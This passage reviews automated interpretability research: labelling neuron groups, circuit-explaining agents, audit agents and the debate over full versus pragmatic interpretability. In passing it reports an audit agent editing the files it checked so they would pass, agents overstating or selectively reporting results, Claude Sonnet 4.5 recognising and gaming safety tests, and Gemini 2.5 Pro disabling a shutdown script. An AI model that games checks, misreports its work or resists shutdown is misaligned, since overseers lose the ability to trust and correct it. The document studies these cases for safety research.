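| Group | Inputs: expert | Inputs: model | Output effects: expert | Output effects: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
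| state | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Average | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

Arora and colleagues conclude that the model is about as good as a person at describing inputs and "vastly better" at describing output effects. The second claim goes too far, because they compared the model with one expert on one circuit, and the model's score is the best of 20 attempts. For input descriptions, raising the number of attempts from 5 to 20 produced substantial gains, so some of the model's advantage on output effects probably also comes from picking the best attempt.

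A language model also scores the descriptions. ADAG's output descriptions often list individual tokens, such as "Columbus, Springfield, Albany, Madison" and other capitals for a group that promotes them. Such a list helps a simulator predict numbers for those tokens. A person might instead write "says a capital", which is a better role label but less helpful for this prediction.

These scores also don't cover the few-word labels that a reader of the graph sees. Two tables in the paper's appendix label the same groups differently. Group 13 is "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one and "Ohio Oklahoma" in the other, and group 3 changes from "not[western southern capitals]" to "not[Arkansas Wisconsin]". The label for group 2, one of the most important groups, changes less, from "capital city first token" to "capital cities".

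### Checking the labels by ablation

Ablation is a better test of ADAG's own groups because it doesn't depend on a simulator. The researchers divided the neurons from all the capitals questions into 64 groups, then set one group at a time to zero on the Dallas question. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

- Without "capital city first token", the top answer was "Texas", at 93.4%.
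- Without "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.
- Without "not[southern capitals]", "Austin" rose to 98.4%.

All three changes fit the labels, and so does a result on another question, where the model prefers "Georgia" to the correct answer, "Atlanta". Removing the group labeled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer.

Most of the labels remain untested, however. For 22 of the 25 groups in the Dallas table, removing the group left "Austin" between 94% and 98.4%. These include "Hawaii Hilo" and "Las Vegas Nevada", which would be expected to matter little here, so a small effect is almost no evidence about whether their labels are right.

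Automation makes it practical to study many prompts. ADAG traced circuits for 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four GPUs. It also found groups of neurons that affect how often a known jailbreak makes the model give harmful medical advice.

### Grouping features by their descriptions

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses GPT-5 mini, without the profiles or the clustering. The model describes each feature from five passages and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions into supernodes, starting with the 50 most influential features. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with roughly 585 features.

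They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated for Gemma 2 2B. Another language model read a description of a supernode and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. It succeeded 81% to 83% of the time for automatic groups of similar size to the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. This test favours the automatic groups because GPT-5 mini had formed them from feature descriptions like these. When the judging model instead had to recognise passages that activate the features, it scored about 82% for both kinds of group.

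On 100 two-step questions about capitals, the pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97. Suppressing that supernode lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activation raised it. The method ignores the graph's edges and each feature's position, so it can find the groups but not the order in which the model uses them. Patel and colleagues suggest using it to generate hypotheses. They annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had GPT-5.4 choose ten for review, and found two of them interesting.

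### Grouping features by how they respond to new prompts

Passages from a general text collection may not show what a feature does on the prompt under study. In probe prompting, Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, have a language model write four or five variations of the original prompt, each about one of its concepts. They measure every feature on these variations and use fixed thresholds to assign one of four roles:

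- A dictionary feature peaks on the same meaningful word every time, such as "Texas".
- A concept feature peaks on several related words.
- A relationship feature is active across much of the prompt.
- A "say X" feature is in the later half of the network and peaks on words like "is" or "the" just before X.

The feature's name comes from the relevant word, and features with the same role and name form a supernode. A reader can trace each label to the threshold that produced it, which isn't possible when a language model writes the label. But the researchers tuned the thresholds on a few circuits without measuring how sensitive the results are to them. The rules also depend on a list of English function words and did not transfer well to French.

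They tested the groups in Gemma 2 2B by suppressing the features for one state, amplifying those for another, and checking whether the model named the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers and 4.2% for the most influential features in the graph. When the target was always Austin, the automatic labels worked for 40 of 49 source states, and hand-made labels for the target features worked for 38.

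Birardi and Paulo designed these controls partly because earlier work had found that automatic interpretability scores can be similar for trained transformers and ones with random weights. The controls also showed that suppressing the original answer is weak evidence. In three of their four subject areas, random features suppressed it more than the labelled features did, but almost never produced the intended new answer.

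The success rate varies with the subject, from 77.8% for book authors to 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters. A pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations of features works, at whatever strength a search finds. The random features had the same advantage, so the labels do pick out useful features. But some of the combinations amplify features for the new capital. Success with those shows that a "say Sacramento" label is right, but not that the model gets to Sacramento through California.

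### Learning the circuit and the roles together

All these methods find the relevant components before labelling them. In *S3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue that a component's role is also evidence of whether it belongs in the circuit, so they learn both together. They give each attention head or neuron three probabilities: that it is unimportant, that it passes information on ("passthrough"), and that it transforms information ("functional"). Training pushes these probabilities towards adding up to 1, and alternates between selecting important components and assigning their roles.

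The role depends on how much a component changes the relations between tokens. If $X$ is its input and $Y$ its output, and $\text{Sim}$ is the table of cosine similarities between all pairs of token positions, the measure is

$$\text{FI} = \frac{\lVert \text{Sim}(X) - \text{Sim}(Y)\rVert}{\lVert \text{Sim}(X)\rVert}.$$

A small value favours "passthrough" and a large value favours "functional". This measure is crude for neurons because it doesn't reflect how strongly a neuron is active. A neuron outputs a single number at each position, and the cosine similarity of two numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they don't.

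Removing the circuit that S³martCirc found for acronyms in GPT-2 Small lowered accuracy by 97.5%, compared with 54.7% for the circuit found by activation patching. The S³martCirc circuit was larger, though, with about 60 components versus 35. When the researchers selected all the components before assigning any roles, the drop was only 4.3%. This suggests that the roles help the search, but it doesn't show that the roles are correct.

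S³martCirc recovered four of the eight heads in the published acronym circuit. It labeled a previous-token head "passthrough" and a letter mover "functional", as the researchers expected. Earlier work had found that the other two recovered heads, 8.11 and 10.10, can each act as a bridge or a letter mover, depending on the intervention. S³martCirc gave each a single label, for the role it classified as dominant.

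Zheng and colleagues made the roles general so that they apply to any task. But the scheme labels both name movers and negative name movers "functional", although their effects are opposite. Someone who knew only these labels couldn't work out which name GPT-2 Small would choose.

### From labelled nodes to an algorithm

More specific labels alone don't solve this problem. ADAG's "Dallas Texas" group seems to combine two groups that are separate in the hand-made Dallas circuit, and ADAG's results for that question include no separate group for Texas. Although the label is accurate and removing the group has a sensible effect, the step from the city to the state is now inside one node, so readers can't tell from the labelled graph whether the model takes that step.

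Even when the groups are right, their labels don't specify how the model combines them. "Texas" and "say a capital" could each add to the logit of "Austin", or the model might respond only when both are active. These possibilities predict different answers when one group is weak. The correlation score can't distinguish them because it stays the same if every prediction is doubled. A description can therefore score perfectly without specifying how strong an effect is, and strength determines the answer when several groups compete.

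When Patel and colleagues tried their pipeline on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that researchers already knew about. For example, a label such as "numbers" can apply to every feature in an addition circuit, so it wouldn't distinguish the path for the last digit from the path for the approximate size of the sum.

Someone still has to propose the missing operations and test them with interchange interventions. Of these pipelines, Birardi and Paulo's comes closest to such a test when they swap only the state features and leave the city and capital features unchanged. Their headline figure of 72.8% combines those runs with the others, and they write that their pipeline doesn't fully identify the model's intermediate variables.

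## Using language-model agents to explain circuits

Some researchers even let an interpretability agent choose the experiments. The agent is a language model that plans them, writes the code, and revises its explanation after seeing the results. Khan, Kohli and colleagues built one such agent, HyVE (for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* HyVE receives an already discovered circuit and a few example inputs and outputs from the model being studied. It has to explain each component and then work out what task the circuit performs.

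### One component, step by step

One of the test models reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, the right outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The circuit has two components, the MLP block in layer 0 and head 1.2. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE analysed the MLP block as follows:

1. **Observation.** It wrote code to compare the block's outputs for different letters, without intervening on the model. The outputs for "x" and for other letters were about 2.65 apart, while those for the other letters were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart.
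2. **Hypothesis.** It proposed that the block marks, at every position, whether the letter is "x".
3. **Causal test.** It replaced the block's output for an "x" with its output for another letter, and then did the reverse. If the hypothesis is right, the model should count the letter as if it had changed. The normalised effects were 0.97 and 0.99, so the switch was almost complete.

If a test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another one, taking into account what it has ruled out. It is instructed to treat ambiguous results as refutations. After three failed hypotheses, it keeps the last as a tentative explanation and moves on to the next component.

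HyVE described head 1.2 less accurately. One of its descriptions correctly states that the head computes the running fraction, but wrongly adds that it attends mainly to the "x" positions. The head attends equally to all positions so far and averages the MLP block's signal, which gives the fraction directly. If it attended mainly to "x", the average would be nearly 1 as soon as one "x" had appeared. In one planned test, HyVE would ablate the head and see how the output changed as the fraction changed. That test can show that the head matters, but not which positions it attends to.

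### A benchmark with known programs

To grade such explanations, Khan and colleagues needed circuits with known algorithms. They took 84 from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers by Gupta and colleagues. Each model starts as a RASP program, which Tracr compiles into weights. To make the weights more realistic while keeping the algorithm known, Gupta and colleagues trained a new transformer to match each compiled model under interchange interventions, and penalised any effect from components outside the circuit.

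Khan and colleagues traced each component back to the variable it computes in the program and wrote down its role. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 163 labelled components. Each circuit has 1.94 labelled components on average and at most ten, so these circuits are much simpler than the 26-head circuit for identifying indirect objects. The researchers left out InterpBench's two indirect-object models because agents might remember the published explanation.

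Each component has a short description and one of five tags:

- A mapper changes the value at each position (72 components).
- A combiner merges several signals into one (33).
- An indicator gives a yes-or-no signal about a token (15).
- An aggregator summarises several positions, for example by counting (32).
- A router moves information from one position to another (11).

The researchers tested HyVE with four language models:

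| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the tags can be guessed from the component type. In this benchmark, every mapper, combiner and indicator is an MLP block, and every aggregator and router is an attention head. Qwen-3-Coder's 67% is barely better than the 64% (104 of 163 tags) that someone would get by calling every MLP block a mapper and every head an aggregator, without running any experiments.

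The descriptions are a harder test. A correct description earns 1 point and a partly correct description earns 0.5, and no model averaged more than 0.59. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the descriptions, and each description received the lower of the two grades. Although both models were also being tested, neither consistently favoured its own descriptions, and their grades agreed well with those of two human raters on a sample.

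The account of the whole task gives less information about the mechanism. HyVE receives example inputs and outputs and is instructed to trust them if they conflict with the roles it has found. An agent can therefore sometimes work out the task without understanding the circuit.

### Where the agents fail

On a sample of 17 components, Khan and colleagues rated 94% of the three commercial models' hypotheses as fully supported by the models' own observations, compared with 41% for Qwen-3-Coder, which often added details it had no evidence for.

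More failures came later, in the causal test. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, averaging 1.71 on a scale from 0 to 2, but about half of its code failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code nearly always ran, but its test plans averaged only 1.24. Typical coding mistakes included giving arrays the wrong shape and misusing the library for inspecting the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the ones tested here, and the newer models may well make fewer coding errors. Badly designed tests would still be a problem, because they run without an error message and return a plausible number.

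To see what each stage of HyVE contributes, the researchers removed the observation stage in one version and the causal test in another. Removing observation caused the largest drop, lowering Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the task from 0.75 to 0.57. Removing the causal test lowered Claude's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.65 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.83 to 0.69. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 0.03 without the test, which could be chance, since its score had a standard deviation of 0.04 when the researchers repeated the analysis on a subset of the circuits.

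An agent's first guess often scores nearly as well as an explanation it has tested. The tests are still necessary because a lucky guess scores the same on the benchmark as a well-supported conclusion, and someone studying an unknown circuit has no answer key to check a guess against.

An agent without a fixed workflow may skip the tests. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It performed a causal intervention on only 15 of them. For 12 others it relied on observations, and for the remaining 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. It still identified the task as often as HyVE did (76.7% of the time), but its tags and descriptions were worse.

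### An addition circuit in Llama 3 8B

The researchers also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B, a normally trained model, uses to add three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". Mamidanna and colleagues published the circuit after the training cutoffs reported for the commercial models, so the agents are unlikely to have memorised it. Khan and colleagues chose ten components and worked out their roles by hand. They deliberately included four that look important but have little or no effect when ablated alone.

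| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's work on head 16.1 illustrates what the loop can add. The head attends mostly to the third number, so the agent first proposed that it does most to carry that number to the end of the prompt. Ablating the head didn't lower accuracy, so the agent proposed instead that it is a backup for heads 15.3 and 15.31. To test this, it ablated all three heads together, and accuracy fell. The researchers' own measurements also support this explanation. Accuracy is 41% with heads 15.3 and 15.31 ablated, and 12% when head 16.1 is ablated as well.

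Gemini 3.1 Pro often mistook signals that correlate with the answer for signals that the model depends on. The logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into logits, can produce such signals. By this measure, the MLP block in layer 31 strongly promotes the correct sum, but it promotes the three original numbers and their pairwise sums almost as strongly, and ablating it lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

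Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best at identifying tasks on the benchmark but did by far the worst here. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the reversal is a reason not to choose an agent by its score on small synthetic circuits.

### An agent and a single pass over the data

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tested a similar agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using six circuits that other researchers had already explained. Two of the circuits identify indirect objects, one in GPT-2 Small and one in Pythia-160M. The others handle the Greater-Than task, acronyms, the colours of objects, and objects in boxes. The circuits range in size from 8 attention heads for acronyms to 64 for objects in boxes.

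The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, could use the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns on prompts it wrote itself. It analysed each component separately, with 14.2 experiments on average, and then Claude grouped the components by role. In the baseline, Claude Opus 4.1 received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote its explanation in a single pass.

GPT-5 judged the agent and the baseline by matching each of their explanations to the closest one in the published study. The two did about equally well, and neither consistently matched the published explanations.

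Haklay and colleagues point out that comparing final answers gives the agent no credit for better research, such as checking whether a role holds on new prompts. The comparison can also be very easy. The published Greater-Than circuit has only two groups, one for all the heads and one for all the MLP blocks, so a judge could match a component to the right group from its type alone.

The agent's experiments don't always lead to better conclusions either. In one run on head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small, the agent tried different verbs, prompts with three people, and prompts about companies. It concluded that the head only identifies human recipients in social situations. This resembles the published label "name mover", but the restriction to humans is probably wrong, since other researchers found that the same head copies letters to complete acronyms.

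*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports a clearer advantage for repeated testing, though for single features instead of circuits. The agent writes 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then revises its description of the feature based on the results. In one case, it changed the description from technical troubleshooting to informal French, which actually activated the feature.

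A revised description beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the agent made up to four revisions, and only one had to beat the original. With four revisions, one of them would come first 80% of the time even if all five descriptions were equally good. The agent also revised using the same measures that determined the winner. These percentages are therefore weak evidence that revising helps, and the French example is more convincing.

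Better tools have not yet clearly helped agents more than extra attempts do, at least in the case of activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites experiments in which these oracles gave interpretability agents no clear gains. A newer benchmark, *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), evaluates agents that independently do research with sparse autoencoders.

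### Does the agent remember the answer?

When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the indirect-object circuit, it described the circuit from memory, without running experiments or searching the web. It correctly listed all three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads, but its list of duplicate-token heads included two incorrect ones. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit from memory, though less accurately.

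This is hard to notice from the agent's work. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms. The explanations also contained mistakes, even though Claude could have recited most of the right answers.

A model can also guess the answer without having read it. Claude said it didn't know the circuit for objects in boxes, but it produced an outline close to the published algorithm from the circuit's name and a single example. Because only a few well-studied tasks are available, an educated guess can be mistaken for a discovery.

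To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced the results with noise on the indirect-object task. They shuffled the values within each result and showed the agent

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled},$$

where $\alpha$ is the noise level. An agent working purely from memory should do equally well at any level. In fact, the accuracy of both the agent and the baseline fell clearly once $\alpha$ was above 0.7, but hardly changed below that.

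The drop shows that the explanations depend at least partly on the experiments. The lack of a drop at lower noise levels is harder to interpret. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the right name and $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent still sees about 0.4 on that name and about the same on some unrelated word. Over several prompts, the right name would keep recurring while the unrelated word would probably vary, so a careful reader could recover the pattern. An agent that remembered the circuit would also know which of the two to ignore. The experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities, and it covers only one circuit.

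### Swapping heads that supposedly do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published explanation. If two heads have the same role, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers exchange two heads' query-key weights (where they attend) and, separately, their output-value weights (what they write), and measure how much each exchange changes the model's next-token probabilities. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is the average of the two changes:

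$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(J_{QK} + J_{OV}\right),$$

where $J$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

From these distances, they calculate a silhouette score for a whole grouping, which is negative if heads are typically closer to another group than to their own. The agent and single-pass values below are averages over repeated runs:

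| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups are better than random ones on every circuit, but they are usually worse than the published groups and not consistently better than those from a single pass. On three circuits, the best of the agent's fifteen runs scored higher than the published groups. The agent might have found a better grouping in those cases, but the best of fifteen runs would also score well partly by luck.

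A more basic limitation is that the score evaluates the groups but not their descriptions. An agent could put all the name movers together, call them previous-token heads, and get the same score as if it had labeled them correctly. The score also covers only attention heads. Greater-Than is missing from the table, and since all the heads in that circuit belong to one published group, there would be no other group to compare them with.

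Distances between heads can mislead too. Two heads that barely affect the output will seem interchangeable whatever they do, because exchanging them changes little. Two heads with the same role may read their input from different directions in the residual stream, and then exchanging their weights would disrupt both. Even the published groups never score above 0.21. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose between several runs of the same agent.

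### Checking claims against code and data

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner, et al., 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an agent that checks interpretability research rather than producing it. The agent reads a report together with its code and data, reruns the experiments, checks whether the results support the conclusions, and tests whether the findings hold on new examples or models.

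They applied it to 30 pieces of research. In ten, an agent had tried to reproduce a published finding, and in another ten, an agent had investigated an open question. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers. Over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the claims, methods and results were consistent.

One agent tried to reproduce the indirect-object circuit. Its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, so it slightly favoured the wrong name, yet the agent concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published result. In the noise experiment, by contrast, bad evidence did affect an agent's explanations.

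Other problems were visible only in the code. An agent studying acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. On the full dataset, MechEvalAgent got 0.72, a better result for the agent's circuit. In a study of how models handle unanswerable questions, ablating the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as ablating random components.

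MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of its checks. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts found and reported 51 they had missed. Agreement fell to about 45% when the agent could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it.

Three of the paper's authors served as the human experts, and only one reviewed each piece of research. MechEvalAgent ran three times, and a failure in any run counted, so it had more chances than the expert to find a problem. It also has some of the faults it looks for. In early versions, it sometimes edited the files it was checking to make them pass, and the researchers had to restrict its access.

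### Before accepting an agent's explanation

1. Read the record of the experiments as well as the conclusion. Check that the agent intervened on the component and that the code ran. HyVE keeps its latest hypothesis when it runs out of attempts, so a confident description may never have passed a test. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers.
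2. Apply the same checks as to a label that a person wrote, such as testing a rival role and ablating the component together with similar ones. It helps to have a second person review the tests, since the human raters of HyVE's plans agreed only moderately about which ones were sound.
3. Ask the same model, without tools, what it thinks the component does. If it already gives the final answer, agreement with a published label adds little support, and the explanation needs to predict something new.
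4. Rerun the code on the full dataset and on examples that the agent didn't choose. Compare the effect with that of random components of the same kind. The experts in Bai and colleagues' study needed 2.2 hours on average to check one piece of research, so an automatic check could come first, provided that it can't edit the original files.
5. Repeat the analysis and see which roles stay the same. With the commercial models, HyVE cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit on the benchmark, so several runs on a small circuit cost much less than an expert's time.

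## The dispute over explaining large models in full

Agents reduce the work of analysing a circuit, but they can find an explanation only if one exists. Researchers disagree about whether large models have one, and they often treat three questions as the same: whether a short algorithm exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether a person has to be able to read it.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, argues that large models probably have no explanation short enough for people to grasp. Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind drop the goal of complete reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and aim for partial understanding that helps with a specific task. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal of understanding networks fully. ARC's *Competing with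 sampling* (2025) proposes formal explanations that an algorithm can use even if no person can read them.

| | Does a short explanation exist? | Can researchers find it? | Must a person be able to read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Probably not | Little sign of it so far | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Possibly | Probably not soon enough | Only the part a task needs |
| Gao | Possibly | Yes for small models, perhaps later for larger ones | Yes |
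| ARC | Yes, about as long as the network itself | Less likely than not | No |

ARC calls an explanation short if its length is at most proportional to the number of parameters, so a short explanation of a large model could still take up terabytes. ARC could therefore be right without Hendrycks and Hiscott being wrong.

### Whether a large model has a short description

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which have huge numbers of parts joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't trace individual molecules, and drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over another.

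The main argument against full explanations is that the models are too large. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. A short summary also has to leave out unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often the cases where a model is dangerous.

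They also cite past failures in the field. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the classifier's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried another dataset. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. These failures are weaker evidence against circuits than they look, because several of the methods were not designed to describe an algorithm, and the essay predates OpenAI's weight-sparse models.

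The size argument is harder to answer. One reply is that training doesn't select for the smallest possible program, so a network can be much larger than its algorithm. The modular-addition network, for example, has 512 MLP neurons, but its algorithm can be written in four steps. However, a task can have a short description even when the model's method does not. Arithmetic has short rules, but Llama 3 8B does it with thousands of neurons that follow narrow rules.

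Another reply is that circuit researchers explain one behaviour at a time, so no single explanation has to cover the whole model. This approach helps someone who wants to understand how a model closes quotation marks, but not someone who wants to know everything the model might do.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. They note that models often keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that a model's organisation matters more than its parts. But a description at this level is even coarser than a circuit, so it should miss unusual cases too.

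*The limited upside of interpretability* argues more generally that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is usually to run it in its environment. Some networks can be predicted more efficiently without running them. ARC's estimate for its 10-parameter network took only a handful of operations, while equally precise random testing would have needed tens of thousands of samples. Nobody has shown the same for a large trained model.

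The opposite view, that networks contain implicit explanations researchers can extract and understand, is also an assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but they call it a hypothesis.

### Partial understanding, judged by results

Nanda's team wants to help the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) go well. They take seriously the possibility that it is two to five years away, and they doubt that complete reverse engineering will be ready in time:

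- Sparse dictionaries still reproduce activations with large errors, which show no sign of going away.
- When an experimenter removes a component, others compensate, so the experiment doesn't give a clean result.
- Models increasingly work through long chains of sampled text and calls to outside tools. An explanation of one next-token prediction covers only a small part of this.
- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace the most capable ones.

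Their experience also made them wary of research without a practical test. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately and sparsely these reconstructed activations, but a lower error didn't show what the autoencoders could be used for. They learned more from predictions they could check, such as that a classifier built on a few features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which mostly turned out to be false. They now recommend choosing a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

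Their main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, because the model recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represents this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not have to work out how the model recognises a test, and sparse-autoencoder features did no better than this direction.

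This is good evidence that partial understanding can expose a broken test, but it doesn't establish that 8% is the right figure. The intervention only partly suppressed the recognition, and Nanda's team acknowledges that it's hard to tell whether such a change comes from less recognition or a side effect. Knowing how the model uses the recognition would help to distinguish the two.

Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve the model's internals. Nanda's team studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown instruction took priority, the model always complied.

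*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers judge interpretability work against simpler methods, they will keep whatever beats those methods, whether or not it produces any understanding. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what larger plan pragmatic interpretability serves. It argues that full understanding could at least provide guarantees, for example that a model reports its beliefs honestly.

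Nanda's team has a partial answer to the first objection, which is that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and have colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. The second objection is stronger, because none of the team's examples comes close to a guarantee. The team still wants ambitious work to continue, calling it one bet among several, but argues that an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere. Nanda seems to have been blunter in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, who introduces it by saying that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

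### The case for understanding everything

Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's weight-sparse study, gives two reasons for wanting full understanding, stressing that this is his personal opinion. One is that behaviour alone may not distinguish between important hypotheses, such as whether a model is scheming or sincerely cooperative. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives little information per attempt.

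Future models will differ from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of seeing which changes would break it. If the method merely seems to work, it could fail without warning.

Gao also disputes the claim that ambitious work lacks a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones predicted from its description and see whether the model performs worse, or they can test a circuit with causal scrubbing. Gao writes that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to start with weaker tests and gradually make them harder. He treats the zero scores as room for improvement, but they also show that the field is far from its goal.

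Gao cites as evidence of progress the contrast between the indirect-object circuit, whose heads have 64 channels each, and circuits in weight-sparse models, which explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Part of this difference comes from studying a different kind of model, so the 16-fold reduction in circuit size compared with a dense model of equal loss is a fairer measure. Gao concedes that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much less interpretable than those in the published circuits. His next target is an interpretable model on the level of 2018's GPT-1, which he hopes would reveal recurring patterns that make GPT-2 easier to interpret.

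The best reply comes from a commenter on Gao's post, who asks what full understanding would mean:

1. A person might be able to answer any question about the model. But models absorb a great deal of detail about the world, and no person can hold all of it.
2. A person might instead look up the relevant details for each question. To be certain of the answer, they would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes it, so they would need to account for everything after all.
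3. A person might settle for a well-supported answer without certainty. Self-repair and heads that work against the behaviour make this hard in practice, and the commenter no longer sees how it differs from the pragmatic approach.

Another commenter argues that the approaches still differ in how useful they could become. If developers train a model against a signal that reveals bad behaviour, the model may learn to hide the signal. Full understanding might be more robust to this, and it would help developers fix the cause of the behaviour. The commenter thinks the work could produce useful results within ten years, with AI doing much of it.

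The companies don't divide neatly between these positions. OpenAI presented its weight-sparse work at ICML in 2026. Anthropic continued to study attention heads and attribution graphs that year, and Gao counts this as an ambitious approach that gives up some rigour to work on large models. But Anthropic also ran the test of Sonnet 4.5 that Google DeepMind uses as its main example of pragmatic work.

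### Explanations for a machine to read

ARC starts from the problem of estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic when this happens too rarely for random testing to detect. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If a developer can tell from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get $10^{-18}$. Estimating those probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples in total, while finding a catastrophe by random testing takes roughly $10^{18}$.

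ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far too complex for people to understand. It conjectures that every network nevertheless has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, from which an algorithm could estimate the network's average output at least as well as random testing could. If the algorithm may use as much computation as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, its estimate has to satisfy

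$$(\text{estimate} - \text{true average})^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \times \text{variance of the output}.$$

For the 432-parameter AlgoZoo network, which is right 95.3% of the time, a budget of 10,000 runs would allow a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points.

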